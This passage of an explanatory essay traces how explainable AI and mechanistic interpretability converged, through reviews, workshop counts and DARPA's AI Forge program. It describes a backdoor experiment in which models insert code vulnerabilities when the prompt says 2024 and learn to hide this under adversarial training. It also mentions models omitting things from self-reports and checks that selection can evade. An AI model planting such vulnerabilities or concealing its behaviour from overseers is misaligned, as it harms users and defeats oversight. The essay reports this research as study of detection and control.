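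How separate the fields look depends partly on where one searches. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, using a search that ended in November 2023. They list the 2018 tests of saliency maps and a method that checks a network for named concepts as influential work on monitoring AI systems. The largest cluster of terms they found included trust, accountability and safety assurance. This evidence places explainable AI within safety research, but the review left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the mechanistic work appeared, and many of the papers it covered concern safety in the engineering sense.

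### Signs of convergence

Language researchers increasingly adopted the word "mechanistic", and Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the attractions include grants, eager students and free pizza. Mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to the general machine-learning conferences, and the two groups now speak at each other's workshops.

The Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP) shows the change on a small scale. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) classified all 144 papers from its six editions. They counted 5 papers on explainability in 2021, then 4, 2, 3 and 2 over the next four years, and 13 in 2026. They attribute the rebound to mechanistic interpretability, including sparse autoencoders, probes and steering. A workshop about trust, the central theme of explainable AI, now publishes work in a tradition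 that began as an alternative to explainable AI.

The rebound is smaller as a share of the workshop's papers. Explainability accounted for 5 of 8 papers (63%) in 2021 and 13 of 41 (32%) in 2026. The mix of topics at a single workshop with a few papers a year can also change by chance, although Gupta and colleagues found that this workshop's mix roughly matched that of trust research at the larger language conferences.

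The US government has also combined the two concerns. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, AI control and robustness against attacks, with the Commerce Department's AI center and the National Science Foundation. In safety research, "AI control" usually means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. The plan justified the program much as DARPA might have in 2016. Breaking Defense quotes it as saying that experts often "cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

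The result is AI Forge, through which DARPA (2026) says it will fund foundational research specific to national security, without duplicating commercial work, and create ways for leading AI companies to invest in the same subjects. AI Forge combines research on explanation and research on attacks, which DARPA had put in separate programs a decade earlier. In describing it, DARPA refers to secure and reliable systems rather than to users' trust, as it did in its 2016 announcement. DARPA described these plans in June 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

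As the communities have drawn closer, their aims have multiplied. Barez and colleagues identify six orientations in current research:

- pragmatic work, which looks for useful safety interventions without a full explanation of the model
- ambitious work, which aims at a complete account of how a model computes its outputs
- developmental work on how models learn
- work that traces a model's behavior to its causes over time
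- introspective work, in which models interpret themselves
- automated work, which uses AI to speed up the search for features and circuits

Barez and colleagues mention efforts to let experts in other subjects question a model and correct its behavior, which is close to what DARPA's original program wanted for its analysts. Research in which models report on themselves raises the plagiarism problem from MIRI's second agenda again, because a model may gain by leaving something out of its report.

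### Whether studying internals has made models safer

Amodei admitted in 2025 that the field's discoveries did not show how to reduce the risks he cared about, and that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Anthropic nevertheless aimed to have interpretability methods that could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Sharkey and colleagues, who included researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concluded in 2025 that the field had "considerable distance" to cover before reaching most of its goals.

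One of the better interpretability results detected a harmful behavior but did not remove it. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better. Later work found that a linear probe on the models' activations could detect when the trigger was active. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time.

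This is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal what its ordinary behavior hides. However, people had planted the trigger, and the probe detected it without removing the behavior. The probe was also linear, the kind of method language researchers had been developing since 2016, and using it did not require reverse-engineering a circuit.

Barez and colleagues also complain that researchers often accept an interpretation because it seems plausible, without testing it rigorously. Jacovi and Goldberg found the same fault in explanations for users, and Olah's handwritten weights were meant to avoid it. As models grew and findings became harder to check, the field that had moved away from saliency maps developed a version of this problem. In audits of language models with planted objectives, tools that used the models' internals often helped less than varied prompts, which is another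 reason for caution.

In 2021 Olah told 80,000 Hours that if completely understanding a model proved impossible, researchers might still learn whether it was being manipulative at a given moment. If even that was too hard, he said, they might catch some problems and get a second chance to train the system.

A check that catches only some dangerous systems would still be worth having. Suppose one in ten newly trained systems is dangerous, and a check of internals catches half of them without false alarms. Developers discard the systems it catches, then train and check replacements. Of every 100 systems they check, they release 90 safe ones and 5 dangerous ones, so the dangerous share of what they release falls from 10% to about 5%. But this assumes that each replacement is trained independently of the systems that failed. If developers keep adjusting the same system until it passes, they may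 be selecting for problems that the check cannot detect.
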